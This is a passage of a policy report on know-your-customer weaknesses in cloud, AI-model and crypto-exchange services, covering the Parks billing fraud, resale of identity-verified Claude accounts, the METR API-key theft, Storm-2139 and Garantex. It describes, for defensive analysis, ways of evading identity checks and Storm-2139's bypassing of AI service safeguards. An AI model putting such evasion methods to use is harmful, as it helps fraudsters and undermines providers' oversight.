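One provider's checks look weakest after it eventually began suspending Parks's accounts. Reddick reports that Parks set up five accounts there and that twice he was using a new one within a day of a suspension for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". If this provider was the Seattle company, it lost an average of $500,000 per account.

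### Turning the coins into dollars

Parks moved the coins through cryptocurrency exchanges, an online payment provider, bank accounts and a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are blockchain entries that people trade as collectibles. Buying and selling an NFT adds a transaction between the mined coins and the dollars. Prosecutors say he did this to disguise the trail, and that he also structured payments to avoid the reporting rules.

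Parks left a lot of records. He mined Ether and Litecoin, which investigators can trace much as they trace bitcoin, and Monero, which hides addresses and amounts. But even selling Monero at an exchange creates an entry in the exchange's books. SecurityWeek reports that Parks moved some of the money into a bank account belonging to CP3O LLC and used it to secure a $75,000 loan. The company name in his cloud accounts' email addresses was therefore also on a bank account that held some of the proceeds.

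The public statements do not explain how investigators first identified him, so crediting the exchanges would be a guess. He had also made himself easy to find by boasting in a September 2022 YouTube video of spending ten days on "a really nice crypto script" and not working for the rest of the year.

Nothing public shows that an exchange or bank blocked the money, though they may have filed suspicious-activity reports, which are confidential. An exchange has little reason to worry about newly mined coins, because they have no criminal history on the blockchain and look the same whether or not the miner paid for the machines. Parks used cryptocurrency to cash out, not to pay for servers, so he had already used the compute by the time an exchange could have stopped him. Even a very strict exchange would only have made it harder for him to spend the proceeds. He was arrested more than two and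 a half years after the mining stopped.

### Why mining at a loss pays a thief

Miners run computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever finds an answer in new coins. Using the two figures from the case,

$3,500,000 ÷ $970,000 ≈ 3.6,

so Parks used about $3.60 of computing for each dollar he mined, or got about 28 cents back per dollar. An honest customer with the same bill would have lost $2.5 million. As The Register noted in its report on the case, people generally accept that mining on rented cloud servers costs more than the coins are worth, and that the only way to profit is not to pay.

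The ratio of mining revenue to compute cost doesn't matter to a thief who doesn't pay for the compute. Parks spent only his time and some transaction fees, so nearly all of the $970,000 was profit. If mining had returned only 3 cents per dollar of compute, he would still have made $105,000 from ten days of programming. Providers therefore can't rely on mining becoming unprofitable to end this kind of fraud.

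The providers may have lost less than the $3.5 million "worth" of resources that prosecutors describe, since that figure is probably the amount billed. If some of the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the providers lost mainly the electricity used to run them. That may be part of the reason providers tolerate some bad debt to keep sign-up easy.

### The same accounts and AI models

Nothing in the court papers suggests that Parks ran an AI model. But a GPU that can mine Ether can also run a language model, and he would not have had to change anything he told the providers. At the round price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $3.5 million buys 1.4 million hours, or 1,000 H100s for 58 days. At the speed used earlier in the report, they would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the outside estimate for training GPT-4.

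That comparison makes the stolen computing look more useful for AI than it was, for two reasons. First, the H100 did not exist in 2021, and some of what Parks took was probably not accelerators at all, because Monero's design favours ordinary processors. Second, his machines were scattered rather than connected in a cluster. The Register puts the total at tens of thousands of high-powered instances over the eight months, while Bitdefender says thousands. Mining works well on scattered machines because each one can guess separately, but training a large model requires machines to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Parks would have struggled to get a cluster like that without a credit check.

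Running a finished model is much more like mining. Each server can hold its own copy and work alone, so someone who wanted to write scam messages in bulk could use accounts like these with almost no changes. Providers would also find this harder to detect than mining, because mining software keeps contacting known mining services, which shows up in network traffic, and a language model doesn't need to contact them.

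A person with a fraudulently opened GPU account also now has less reason to mine with it and more reason to run models or sell access to them. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so Ether, the main coin that people mined with GPUs, can no longer be mined. Microsoft's cloud allowed mining on certain subscription types in 2021 but has required explicit approval since 2022, according to The Register.

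### Which check would have stopped him

Verifying who owned the companies would probably not have stopped the first account, because the owner was an American with registered businesses who had not yet cheated the provider. It would have helped a great deal with the next four, provided that staff compared each new customer's owner with the owners of suspended accounts. Invented names would have failed the check. The burden on honest customers depends on when the provider verifies ownership. If every sign-up required it, millions of people renting tiny servers would have to send documents. If the provider asked only when a customer wanted a large quota or deferred billing, the 20 minutes that Commerce estimated per customer would be little to ask in return for a line of credit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

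Prepayment would have ended the scheme on the first day, because Parks would have had to spend $3.60 to mine a dollar. But it burdens honest customers, who would have to pay a month's rent in advance and often don't know how much they will use. A milder option is to charge the customer each time the unpaid balance reaches a fixed amount and stop the machines if the payment fails. With a limit of $10,000, five accounts could have cost the provider roughly $50,000.

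Raising quotas more slowly has a similar effect if the provider ties them to bills the customer has paid. Suppose a new account may use $1,000 of compute in its first month and the limit doubles after each paid invoice. A customer who never pays stays at the $1,000 limit. An honest startup that wants the $14,400 server has to wait four months, which could ruin it in a competitive market. The provider would therefore need to let customers skip the wait by prepaying or passing a proper credit check, but a plausible claim about 10,000 students should not be enough to qualify.

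Shared records between providers would have saved less. At best, a warning from the first provider would have prevented the loss at the second, and only if the first had noticed in time. Both descriptions of the scheme place it in the same eight months, so the two frauds may have overlapped. Sharing could also hurt honest customers, because a billing dispute with one provider could lead all the others to refuse them service. Egan and Heim's antitrust concerns apply here too. A provider can check its own records without these difficulties, and that alone might have caught the accounts Parks opened the day after a suspension.

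Limits on unpaid use look like the best value against Parks, though they would do nothing about a customer who pays in full.

### Before and after Parks

Parks was not the first to find this weakness. In 2019 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington announced charges against Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. According to The Block's *DOJ charges cryptocurrency miner for stealing $5M worth of computing power* (2019), prosecutors alleged that Ho used more than $5 million in cloud services without paying between October 2017 and February 2018, and was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by data usage.

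Ho allegedly opened his accounts with stolen identities and card details. cryptonewz (2019) reports that he posed as a well-known California game developer, among others, and persuaded providers to give him higher privileges and deferred billing, as Parks did three years later. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed. Prepayment is a weaker defence against this kind of fraud, because the first payments go through and somebody else bears the loss.

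The best official figures for more recent years come from Microsoft, one of the likely victims. Its *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025, or around 14 billion over the year. A later Microsoft summary describes them as "bot-driven or fake" sign-ups. The figure is not specific to cloud computing accounts, and a bot filter might well have let Parks through, since he was a person with five accounts and a company.

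Microsoft also rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications from businesses to become its partners, a group that includes resellers of its services. This is closer to what Parks did, because the applicant has to pass as a business. Both figures count only the attempts Microsoft caught, so they show that people keep trying but don't measure how many still get a large quota and a deferred bill.

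## Borrowed identities and stolen keys: Claude accounts and the METR theft

Charles Parks lied about what his accounts were for, but he opened and used them himself. An identity check can also fail when every detail on the form is true, either because a real person passed it for somebody else or because a thief later took over the account. The clearest recent examples of both involve hosted AI models. The provider runs these models on accelerators it controls and customers use them over the internet, so nobody in these cases rented a chip.

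A cloud account is similar to a Claude account in the ways that matter most. It has a named owner and secret keys that let software act for that owner, and someone with a borrowed name or a stolen key can use it to order servers. A company hosting a model can read suspicious requests and refuse to answer them, but a cloud provider normally can't see what a customer is computing, and a customer with accelerators can run a model that has no safeguards. Small accounts are easier to combine when they give access to a hosted model, because each request is independent and a thousand small accounts can therefore replace one large one. Training a model requires a cluster, which a thousand small cloud accounts don't provide.

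### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. For a while it enforced these rules mainly by requiring phone numbers, foreign credit cards and matching billing addresses, much like the AWS sign-up. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which no other major consumer AI service had done.

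The checks are still selective. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that some users might face them. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine platform checks.

A person has to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a selfie with a phone. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs, which rules out some of the cheapest forgeries. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person acting for it shows ID. These details do not include who owns the company, although the ownership rule depends on that, so a front company could supply them all truthfully.

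An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep copies. Hackers who broke into Anthropic's systems would therefore not find stored passport images there, though a breach of Persona could still expose them.

### The trade in verified accounts

*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has produced a strange business"; Antipov, 2026) reports that some Chinese resellers are responding to these checks by discussing services that make fake identity documents with AI. Others allegedly pay real people to go through the check, then sell the accounts.

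The best-known story about paying people to complete the identity check has little evidence behind it. Someone on RedNote, a Chinese social network, claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete the check in person. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id reported the claim, and it spread widely. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), a post on an Indonesian blog, discusses a similar account circulating on X and notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed it. Antipov likewise found no independent confirmation that anyone had completed the deals in the RedNote post.

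The advertisements are better evidence, although they don't prove that the accounts exist or work. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 found sellers offering accounts in the names of Indonesians for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340), depending on the subscription. The sellers would not guarantee that Anthropic wouldn't ban the account later. *Код вне доступа* (Белый, 2026), an article in the newspaper Izvestia, reports that Russians were overpaying for Claude accounts that might not work. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) repeats a claim by the Telegram channel Baza that people in Russia were verifying accounts with documents from citizens of the CIS, a group of former Soviet states.

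Qian, relying partly on informal conversations, describes agents who recruit people in Africa and Latin America. She also gives an earlier example from Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises. Traders obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. So the motorcycle trip may be an invention, but paying poor people to pass a biometric check is cheap and has been done before. A trade in borrowed Claude identities probably exists, though nobody has published a good estimate of its size.

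People who lend their faces for identity checks get a small one-time payment but may face the consequences for years. Qian points out that whoever holds the images can reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the person pictured may take the blame.

Identity checks can also shut out honest customers. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that people with Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their accounts suspended after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the subscriber in New Zealand would lose access after showing a real passport, while a reseller's customer would keep access by using someone else's.

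### Forged documents and faces

If that trade exists, it would be a small piece of evidence that the checks work, because a seller who could forge documents reliably would not need to pay villagers. Members of the Chinese-language forums that Antipov describes also complain that the AI-made documents are poor, and they warn each other that the people running such services may be collecting users' photographs.

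Other evidence is less encouraging. Qian writes that AI services have produced fake IDs good enough to pass verification at major platforms, and that criminals have used deepfakes to pass remote face checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity check, and stored the verified accounts for later. Fadilpašić's *Web fraud enters a new age* (2026) reports that complete "synthetic identities" sell for as little as $200. These typically combine real and invented details to make a person who doesn't exist.

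Persona has published the most detailed figures. According to Antipov's account of them, the company analysed more than 27 million selfies that businesses in various industries rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. In 86.2 percent of cases, someone had presented a fake image or other imitation to the camera, and 76.5 percent of the attempts involved no AI-generated images.

Excellent deepfakes may well account for more of the fraud that Persona misses than of the fraud it catches, because they pass the check and never appear among the rejected selfies. Persona catches and counts cruder fakes, such as a photo of a printed photo. It also sells identity checks, so it has an interest in how the figures look. The figures are good evidence that crude fakes are still common, but they don't show what share of forgeries get through, which is the number a provider most needs.

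None of this applies to a villager holding her own identity card. The document is genuine, the face matches it and the selfie is live. The provider needs to know who will use the account afterwards, and the check can't show that. In September 2026 Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks after they are complete, which could perhaps detect forty strangers verifying from one village in a few days. It isn't known whether Anthropic uses it, or how well Persona can detect people who are verifying on someone else's behalf.

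### Three weeks on METR's key

A thief who steals access to an existing account doesn't have to go through an identity check. METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had an API key stolen in March 2026. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account to charge, so anyone who has the key can spend that account's money.

As METR (2026) explained in August, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that contained the key. AI had written much of the app on that server, and a flaw in the app switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took the key and left a way to get back in. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive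 data.

The account belonged to METR, a real organisation that the model's developer trusted enough to give it free credits. A stricter identity check would have confirmed METR's identity. The thief who took the key then benefited from the developer's trust in METR.

The theft averaged about $28,600 a day, enough to rent about 475 H100s for the whole three weeks at $2.50 per GPU per hour. METR gave three reasons for not noticing. Its staff regularly run huge tests and were used to odd error messages that often meant nothing, including ones about hitting usage limits. Not all users could see on their dashboard the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. And because the credits were free, METR received no bill and had no budget to run out. At the time, METR also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

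Once staff realised that the usage wasn't part of a test, they cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and told the AI company. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual use of its keys, shortened the life of its credentials and tried to eliminate meaningless alerts. Researchers now need a security review before they put an app on the public internet.

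A bill makes a theft much easier to notice. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February 2026 someone used its stolen key to run up $82,314 on Google's Gemini models in roughly two days. This thief spent faster than the METR thief, but for a much shorter time. When the story came out in March, Google had not agreed to reduce the bill.

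### Selling access to other people's accounts

Some thieves resell the access they steal. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members used customers' credentials exposed in public sources to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered the services to get around the safeguards and sold access to other people, many of whom made sexual images of celebrities without consent.

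Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to teiss, which also reported that the group appeared to have targeted other AI providers. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

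The abused accounts were in the victims' names, so their records would not have led Microsoft straight to these people. The lawsuit helped identify them. Microsoft was watching the group's online channels, where members began guessing who the "John Does" were, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One email alleged that a service selling stolen access had more than 3,500 users, but the sender had a reason to exaggerate, so the figure is only a hint of the scale.

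Microsoft says the case disrupted the group and will deter others. The disruption is plausible, since the group lost its website, but later events show less evidence of deterrence. Anthropic reports that by 2026 several criminal groups had made stealing access to AI their sole aim, and they sell it through brokers. One political hacker ran attacks for a month using only stolen keys, and another group used one stolen key for about three weeks, as long as METR's thief did.

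Anthropic says a stolen key gives a thief something to sell, computing that somebody else pays for, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. This cover is a direct drawback of relying on identity. When a provider has carefully verified a customer, its staff may take longer to suspect that account, and they will first contact the owner instead of the thief.

### Limiting what an account can do

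Spending limits, usage alerts and short-lived keys all work without identifying the thief. The estimates below apply these measures to the two thefts above, assuming that each thief spent money at a steady rate and couldn't get another key.

| | METR | Company in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | about $600,000 | $82,314 |
| Alert, and someone cancels the key after 12 hours | $14,300 | $20,600 |
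| Key that expires after 24 hours | $28,600 | $41,200 |
| Spending limit of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A spending limit would have been the best safeguard for the Mexican company. Even a limit at twice its normal monthly bill would have stopped the thief at $360. METR is a harder case because its legitimate use is large and irregular. A $1,000 limit might have interrupted its own tests on the first morning, and a limit high enough to avoid that would have let the thief take much more.

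Alerts don't interrupt anyone's work, but they only work if someone reads and believes them. METR's staff had seen so many meaningless warnings that one more might not have helped, so removing those was probably as useful as adding new ones. An alert that arrives on a Friday night may also go unread until Monday.

A short-lived key helps most when a copy leaks by accident, since it may have expired by the time a thief finds it. It protects much less against a thief who still has access to the place where new keys arrive. METR's attacker had kept a way back into the server, so even if the key had been replaced every day, the attacker might have stolen each new one. Anthropic describes malicious software that does this on a larger scale, sending criminals each new login from an infected computer.

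In these thefts the customer is the victim and wants the controls to work, but someone using a borrowed identity has no reason to set a low limit or report strange activity, so the provider has to impose the controls itself. It can restrict what a new account may use, or ask for another live selfie at unpredictable times. Repeated selfies would force a reseller to stay in touch with the villager in Sumatra for as long as the account was in use. But they would be little use for an API key, because the software using it runs day and night with nobody in front of a camera.

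Cloud providers' quotas already limit what a thief can do with stolen keys. A thief who steals the keys to a company's cloud account can't order any H100s if the company's quota for them is zero. Customers who don't need accelerators are therefore safer if they never ask for a higher quota, and providers could lower quotas that customers have stopped using. The most attractive accounts to steal belong to AI companies, which have large quotas and bills so big that an extra $14,400 may not stand out.

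### What it costs to buy a name

People who doubt identity checks often argue that they are pointless because anyone can buy a way past them. Qian argues more carefully that each new barrier raises the cost of access and so creates a profitable business for whoever can lower it again. She writes mainly about Chinese resellers that pass requests from many customers to Claude through accounts the resellers control. Anthropic sees the reseller's connection and the name on the account, but not the person making the request. When Anthropic bans an account, she says, suppliers can replace it within hours.

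These resellers charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price. Qian explains the discount by free trial credits, subscriptions that several people share, stolen cards and, by some developers' accounts, the sale of customers' conversations, so the low price doesn't necessarily mean that the checks have added nothing to the cost. Customers also may not get the model they paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with about 84 percent for the real model. Reliable access to the real model, with no one copying the conversation, presumably costs much more than a tenth of the official price.

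A higher price does slow down anyone who needs many accounts. Anthropic attributes its largest case to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who it says used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. They had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned it they quickly moved to a second pool. At $200 each, 5,000 synthetic identities would cost $1 million, which a company of that size can afford. Recruiting real people would be slower. A recruiter who signed up 20 a day would need 250 days to reach 5,000, and would have to start again after a ban. Anthropic asks only some users for ID, so the operators of a pool like this may never have had to buy identities or recruit people.

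The monthly cost of an account depends as much on how long it survives as on its price. A $200 identity adds about $33 a month if the account lasts six months, but about $870 a month if Anthropic bans it after a week. The sellers that HK01 found refused to guarantee their accounts, so buyers bore the risk of an early ban.

Action against sellers can also reduce the number of fake accounts, at least for a while. In December 2023 Microsoft took legal action to shut down the websites of a business that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60 percent, close to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. But the company was still blocking huge numbers of bot sign-ups in early 2025.

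A borrowed identity also leaves investigators with someone to interview. The villager met the recruiter, or at least received money from somebody, and may remember a name or have a phone number, which makes her a better lead than an invented person. How much that helps depends on whether the police in her country care that someone broke an American company's terms of service. They probably don't for ordinary account resale, but they might if somebody had used the account to attack a hospital.

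For rented accelerators, the price of a borrowed identity matters much less than the limits on the account opened with it. A $200 identity adds only 1.4 percent to the $14,400 monthly cost of an eight-H100 server. If the provider limited each new account to $1,000 in its first month, renting that server for a month would take 15 accounts and $3,000 of identities, or about a fifth of the rent. The buyer would also have to move the work to a new account every 50 hours, and the provider would get 15 chances to notice. A fraud gang could still manage this. But a barred company that wants 1,000 connected H100s can't spread them over hundreds of borrowed identities, so it needs one company that can pass a credit check and answer questions from the provider's staff. Setting up that company costs far more than $200, but it is still affordable for a buyer paying $1.8 million a month in rent.

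## Garantex: what a lax exchange lets through

Someone who pays a cloud provider in cryptocurrency may have to pass an exchange's checks as well as the provider's, and the exchange's checks depend on its managers' willingness to enforce them. Garantex, an exchange run mainly from Moscow, handled about $100 billion in cryptocurrency between 2019 and 2025, and US prosecutors say its managers knowingly let criminals use it. There is no documented case of anyone buying or renting accelerators with money that went through Garantex. But the public record on it is unusually detailed for a lax exchange, and the same weaknesses would affect any provider that accepted cryptocurrency.

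### An exchange without a licence

Garantex opened in 2019 and registered in Estonia, which required it to run AML checks. It did most of its business in Moscow and St Petersburg, where customers exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market*, Garantex lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, after regulators found links to wallets that criminals used and critical failings in its AML checks. The Treasury sanctioned Garantex on April 5, 2022, and tied more than $100 million of its transactions to criminals and darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods.

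Garantex kept running for almost three more years. Russia does not formally register exchanges (The Moscow Times, *Russia-Linked Crypto Exchange Grinex Says Lost Over $13Mln in Cyberattack*, 2026), so losing the Estonian licence did not shut Garantex out of its main market. US prosecutors say it was also required to register with FinCEN because it did business in the US, but never registered.

Much of what is publicly known about Garantex's inner workings comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two of its managers, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda. These are allegations, not a court's findings, but they are specific enough to show where the exchange's checks failed.

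### Following a deposit through the checks

Suppose a ransomware gang, which locks its victims' files and demands payment, has $20,000 in bitcoin and wants to exchange it for ordinary currency. A strict exchange, like a bank, first identifies the customer, checks sanctions lists and, if the customer is a company, finds out who owns it.

Garantex often learned little or nothing about its customers, according to the indictment. It had no real information about the people behind accounts named "Drug", "hacker", "taliban" and "God".

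When the gang's bitcoin arrives, the exchange screens the wallet it came from. Blockchain-analysis companies keep databases of addresses they have linked to ransomware, thefts and drug markets, and they score each deposit by how closely its coins connect to those addresses. Nobody can stop a bitcoin transfer from arriving, so the exchange rejects a deposit by keeping the coins out of the customer's balance while staff investigate.

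Garantex paid for this screening and mostly ignored the results. Between May 2019 and April 2022, one analysis company gave about 15,000 deposits its highest possible risk score. Garantex rejected 247 of them, marked 18 more as suspected or fraudulent, and accepted the other 98 percent. A high score doesn't prove a crime. A careful exchange might clear some of these deposits after asking questions, but it is hard to believe that one could honestly clear 98 percent, especially without knowing who the customers were. Garantex did no screening from April 2022 to June 2023. After it resumed, a different company flagged 20 deposits as terrorist financing, and Garantex processed all of them.

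Under the travel rule, when the gang sends coins from one exchange to another, the sending exchange passes on the names in a separate message. The receiving exchange checks them against sanctions lists and its own records, and can hold the money if it finds a problem. The US rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, while the EU's has no minimum. If the gang withdraws to a self-custodial wallet, there is no second exchange to receive the message. An exchange that doesn't know its customers' names can hardly pass them on, though the indictment does not discuss the travel rule.

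An exchange holds its customers' coins, so it can freeze an account while it investigates. In December 2022 Besciokov identified two accounts that he believed were moving money from the Lazarus Group, hackers thought to work for the North Korean government. One kept trading until April 2023 and the other until July. Another customer admitted to Garantex that his account was probably being used to launder drug money, and he was still using it more than a year later.

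Finally, an exchange reports its suspicions to the authorities and answers their questions. Garantex allegedly gave Russian police incomplete answers about an account belonging to its co-owner, Mira Serda, telling them it was unverified although Garantex had his identity documents on file. But in a 2024 statement to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, Garantex said that it tried to prevent illegal use and had cooperated with European and US authorities until the US sanctioned it.

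If the indictment is right, Garantex's most serious failure was that its managers had the screening warnings and let the money through anyway, so better software would not have helped. A regulator who only checks that an exchange has bought screening software would miss this. It is more useful to sample the highest-risk deposits and check what the exchange did with each one.

### How the money reached stricter exchanges

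Exchanges normally pool their customers' coins. If the gang deposits $20,000 in bitcoin and withdraws $20,000 in another currency the next day, the withdrawal comes out of the pool, and only the exchange's own books, not the blockchain, link it to the deposit. A strict exchange that receives money from Garantex therefore can't tell the gang's coins from those of an honest customer in Moscow.

The safest response is to refuse everything from Garantex, as US exchanges had to do after the sanctions, but they first had to recognise its wallets. From early 2023, Garantex changed the addresses of its main wallets every day, so lists of known addresses quickly went out of date. Between April 2022 and May 2024, one US exchange handled more than 5,470 transactions with Garantex, worth over $83 million in total. The average was about $15,200, slightly more than a month's rent for the eight-H100 server.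 A second US exchange handled about 3,700 bitcoin transactions worth some $5.5 million, or roughly $1,500 each.

These exchanges still knew who their customers were, assuming they had checked them properly, but they could no longer judge where the customers' money came from. That helps a criminal who has a clean identity, or has bought one, and needs somewhere to get rid of dirty coins.

A lax exchange can also open an account at a strict one. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2026) describes exchanges that pose as individual customers and then move far more money than an individual would. All the lax exchange's customers can then trade through one account under one name. Garantex seems to have done something similar. Prosecutors say it laundered $22 million from a hack in June 2022 partly through an account that Besciokov had registered in his own name at another exchange and used to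 support Garantex's operations.

FATF adds that exchanges with weak checks spend less on compliance and can offer lower prices. This draws in honest customers too, and their trades presumably make the criminal ones harder to pick out.

### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The best known is USDT, issued by the company Tether. Tether controls the program that records who owns USDT and can block any address. The owner of a blocked address can still see the tokens but can't send them. Some issuers can also destroy frozen tokens when the authorities ask. Bitcoin has no issuer, so investigators who want to seize it need either the secret key or an exchange that holds the coins.

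In December 2023, a Garantex administrator reassured customers on Telegram that Tether blocked only wallets on the US sanctions list, and that the government was slow to add new ones. Relying on this was reasonable for another fifteen months. In March 2025, Tether blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion rubles (roughly $28 million), and Garantex suspended all its services, according to Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025). Garantex had kept operating through three years of sanctions before that. The freeze also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, since Garantex had hundreds of thousands of users and their money was pooled.

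An issuer has to freeze tokens before they move. The Hacker News' *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026) describes how a thief stole USDT from Garantex's successor in April 2026 and quickly swapped it for a currency that Tether couldn't freeze. Criminals can also switch to a different stablecoin. FATF reports that after an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Such a coin is less useful, though, because its owners still have to find someone who will accept it.

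### The seizure and the move to Grinex

On March 6, 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's website and servers. They also froze more than $26 million in cryptocurrency, probably much of the same money that Tether had blocked. The Record's *Garantex crypto exchange taken down* reports that US officials had already copied the servers, including the customer and accounting databases. These records may prove more useful than the frozen coins because they can connect deposits with withdrawals. Even an account called "God" may be linked to an email address or a bank transfer. Police in India reportedly arrested Besciokov soon afterwards (Willkie, 2025).

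The business moved to a new exchange, Grinex, within days of the seizure. TRM Labs' *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit* (2026) traces the preparations to December 2024, when Grinex was incorporated in Kyrgyzstan. In January 2025, Garantex began moving money into A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian ruble. After the seizure, Telegram channels connected to Garantex advertised Grinex to Garantex's old customers, and Garantex's organisers gave those customers A7A5 to replace their frozen balances.

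The US sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, along with three executives and six associated companies. Grinex suspended operations on April 16, 2026, after a theft. It blamed foreign intelligence services without giving evidence. TRM Labs thinks an outside attack is more likely than theft by the owners, partly because the thief took so little. Grinex put the loss at about $13 million, the lowest estimate. *Grinex Processed $16.54B Before Suspension* (Sypalo, 2026), written for the analysis company Global Ledger, gives both $19.4 million and $25.4 million.

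The figures for the two exchanges' total business also need some care, because they count different things.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $96 billion | U.S. Department of Justice | Garantex's cryptocurrency transactions since April 2019; no method given |
| Over $100 billion | TRM Labs | Garantex's transactions before the seizure, from blockchain analysis |
| Over $100 million | U.S. Department of the Treasury | Garantex's transactions linked to criminals and darknet markets, as of April 2022 |
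| $16.54 billion | Sypalo | USDT and A7A5 going into and out of Grinex, March 2025 to April 2026 |

The Treasury's figure is about a thousandth of the first two. Part of the gap comes from the dates, since Garantex operated for three more years after April 2022. More of it probably comes from the method, because analysts can only count money they have traced to a known criminal. The true criminal share must be higher than 0.1 percent, but nobody outside the investigation can say how much higher. TRM Labs also writes that 82 percent of Garantex's volume was "linked to sanctioned entities globally". That figure is hard to interpret because Garantex was itself sanctioned from April 2022.

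Sypalo's total counts money once when it enters Grinex and again when it leaves, so about $8 billion is a better estimate of what passed through. Her incoming and outgoing figures for A7A5 don't add up to her total for it, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint.

### The rules after Garantex

The EU sanctioned Garantex in February 2025 and restricted Grinex and A7A5 later that year. Since May 24, 2026, it has banned dealings with all Russian and Belarusian crypto providers instead of listing them one at a time. TRM Labs' *EU Adopts 20th Sanctions Package on Russia* attributes the change to successors like Grinex. A successor can still register in another country, so the next round of sanctions added 14 crypto platforms outside Russia, according to Cooley's *The EU 21st Russian Sanctions Package Is Here* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *EU Adopts 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia, Expands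 Anti-Circumvention Efforts* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how the ban applies to decentralised platforms, where a program on a blockchain carries out the trades and there may be no company to punish.

From July 10, 2027, a second EU rule will forbid exchanges and other crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through currencies such as Monero. People will still be able to use self-custodial wallets. The ban should make it harder for an exchange with weak checks to operate openly inside the EU, as Garantex did for its first two years. It wouldn't have stopped Garantex, though, because the exchange had no EU licence after February 2022.

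#### How many countries apply the travel rule

FATF's July 2026 survey sounds encouraging. Of the 109 countries and territories that answered the question, 91 had passed a travel rule law. That is 83 percent, up from 73 percent a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any action against an exchange over it. (FATF's own summary says "almost half", which doesn't match the 60 percent in the body of the report.)

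That leaves 36 of the 205 places in FATF's worldwide network that say they have both passed the rule and done something to enforce it. These answers are also self-reported. FATF's assessors, who examine the laws themselves, found that only 43 of the 149 countries they had assessed by April 2026 met or mostly met the standard that includes the travel rule. Some of those assessments are several years old and the standard covers other checks too, so the number of countries that comply with the travel rule may be higher. FATF points out that many of the laws are recent and supervisors are still setting up.

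The travel rule works only if both exchanges in a transfer comply. If every exchange in one country complies and none in another does, transfers between the two still arrive without reliable names.

#### US law on stablecoins

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and takes effect on January 18, 2027, sets up a federal system for companies that issue stablecoins. In April 2026 FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed rules that would treat these issuers as financial institutions. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that issuers would need AML programmes like a bank's and the ability to block, freeze and reject transactions. Every issuer under the act would then have to be able to carry out a freeze like Tether's in 2025.

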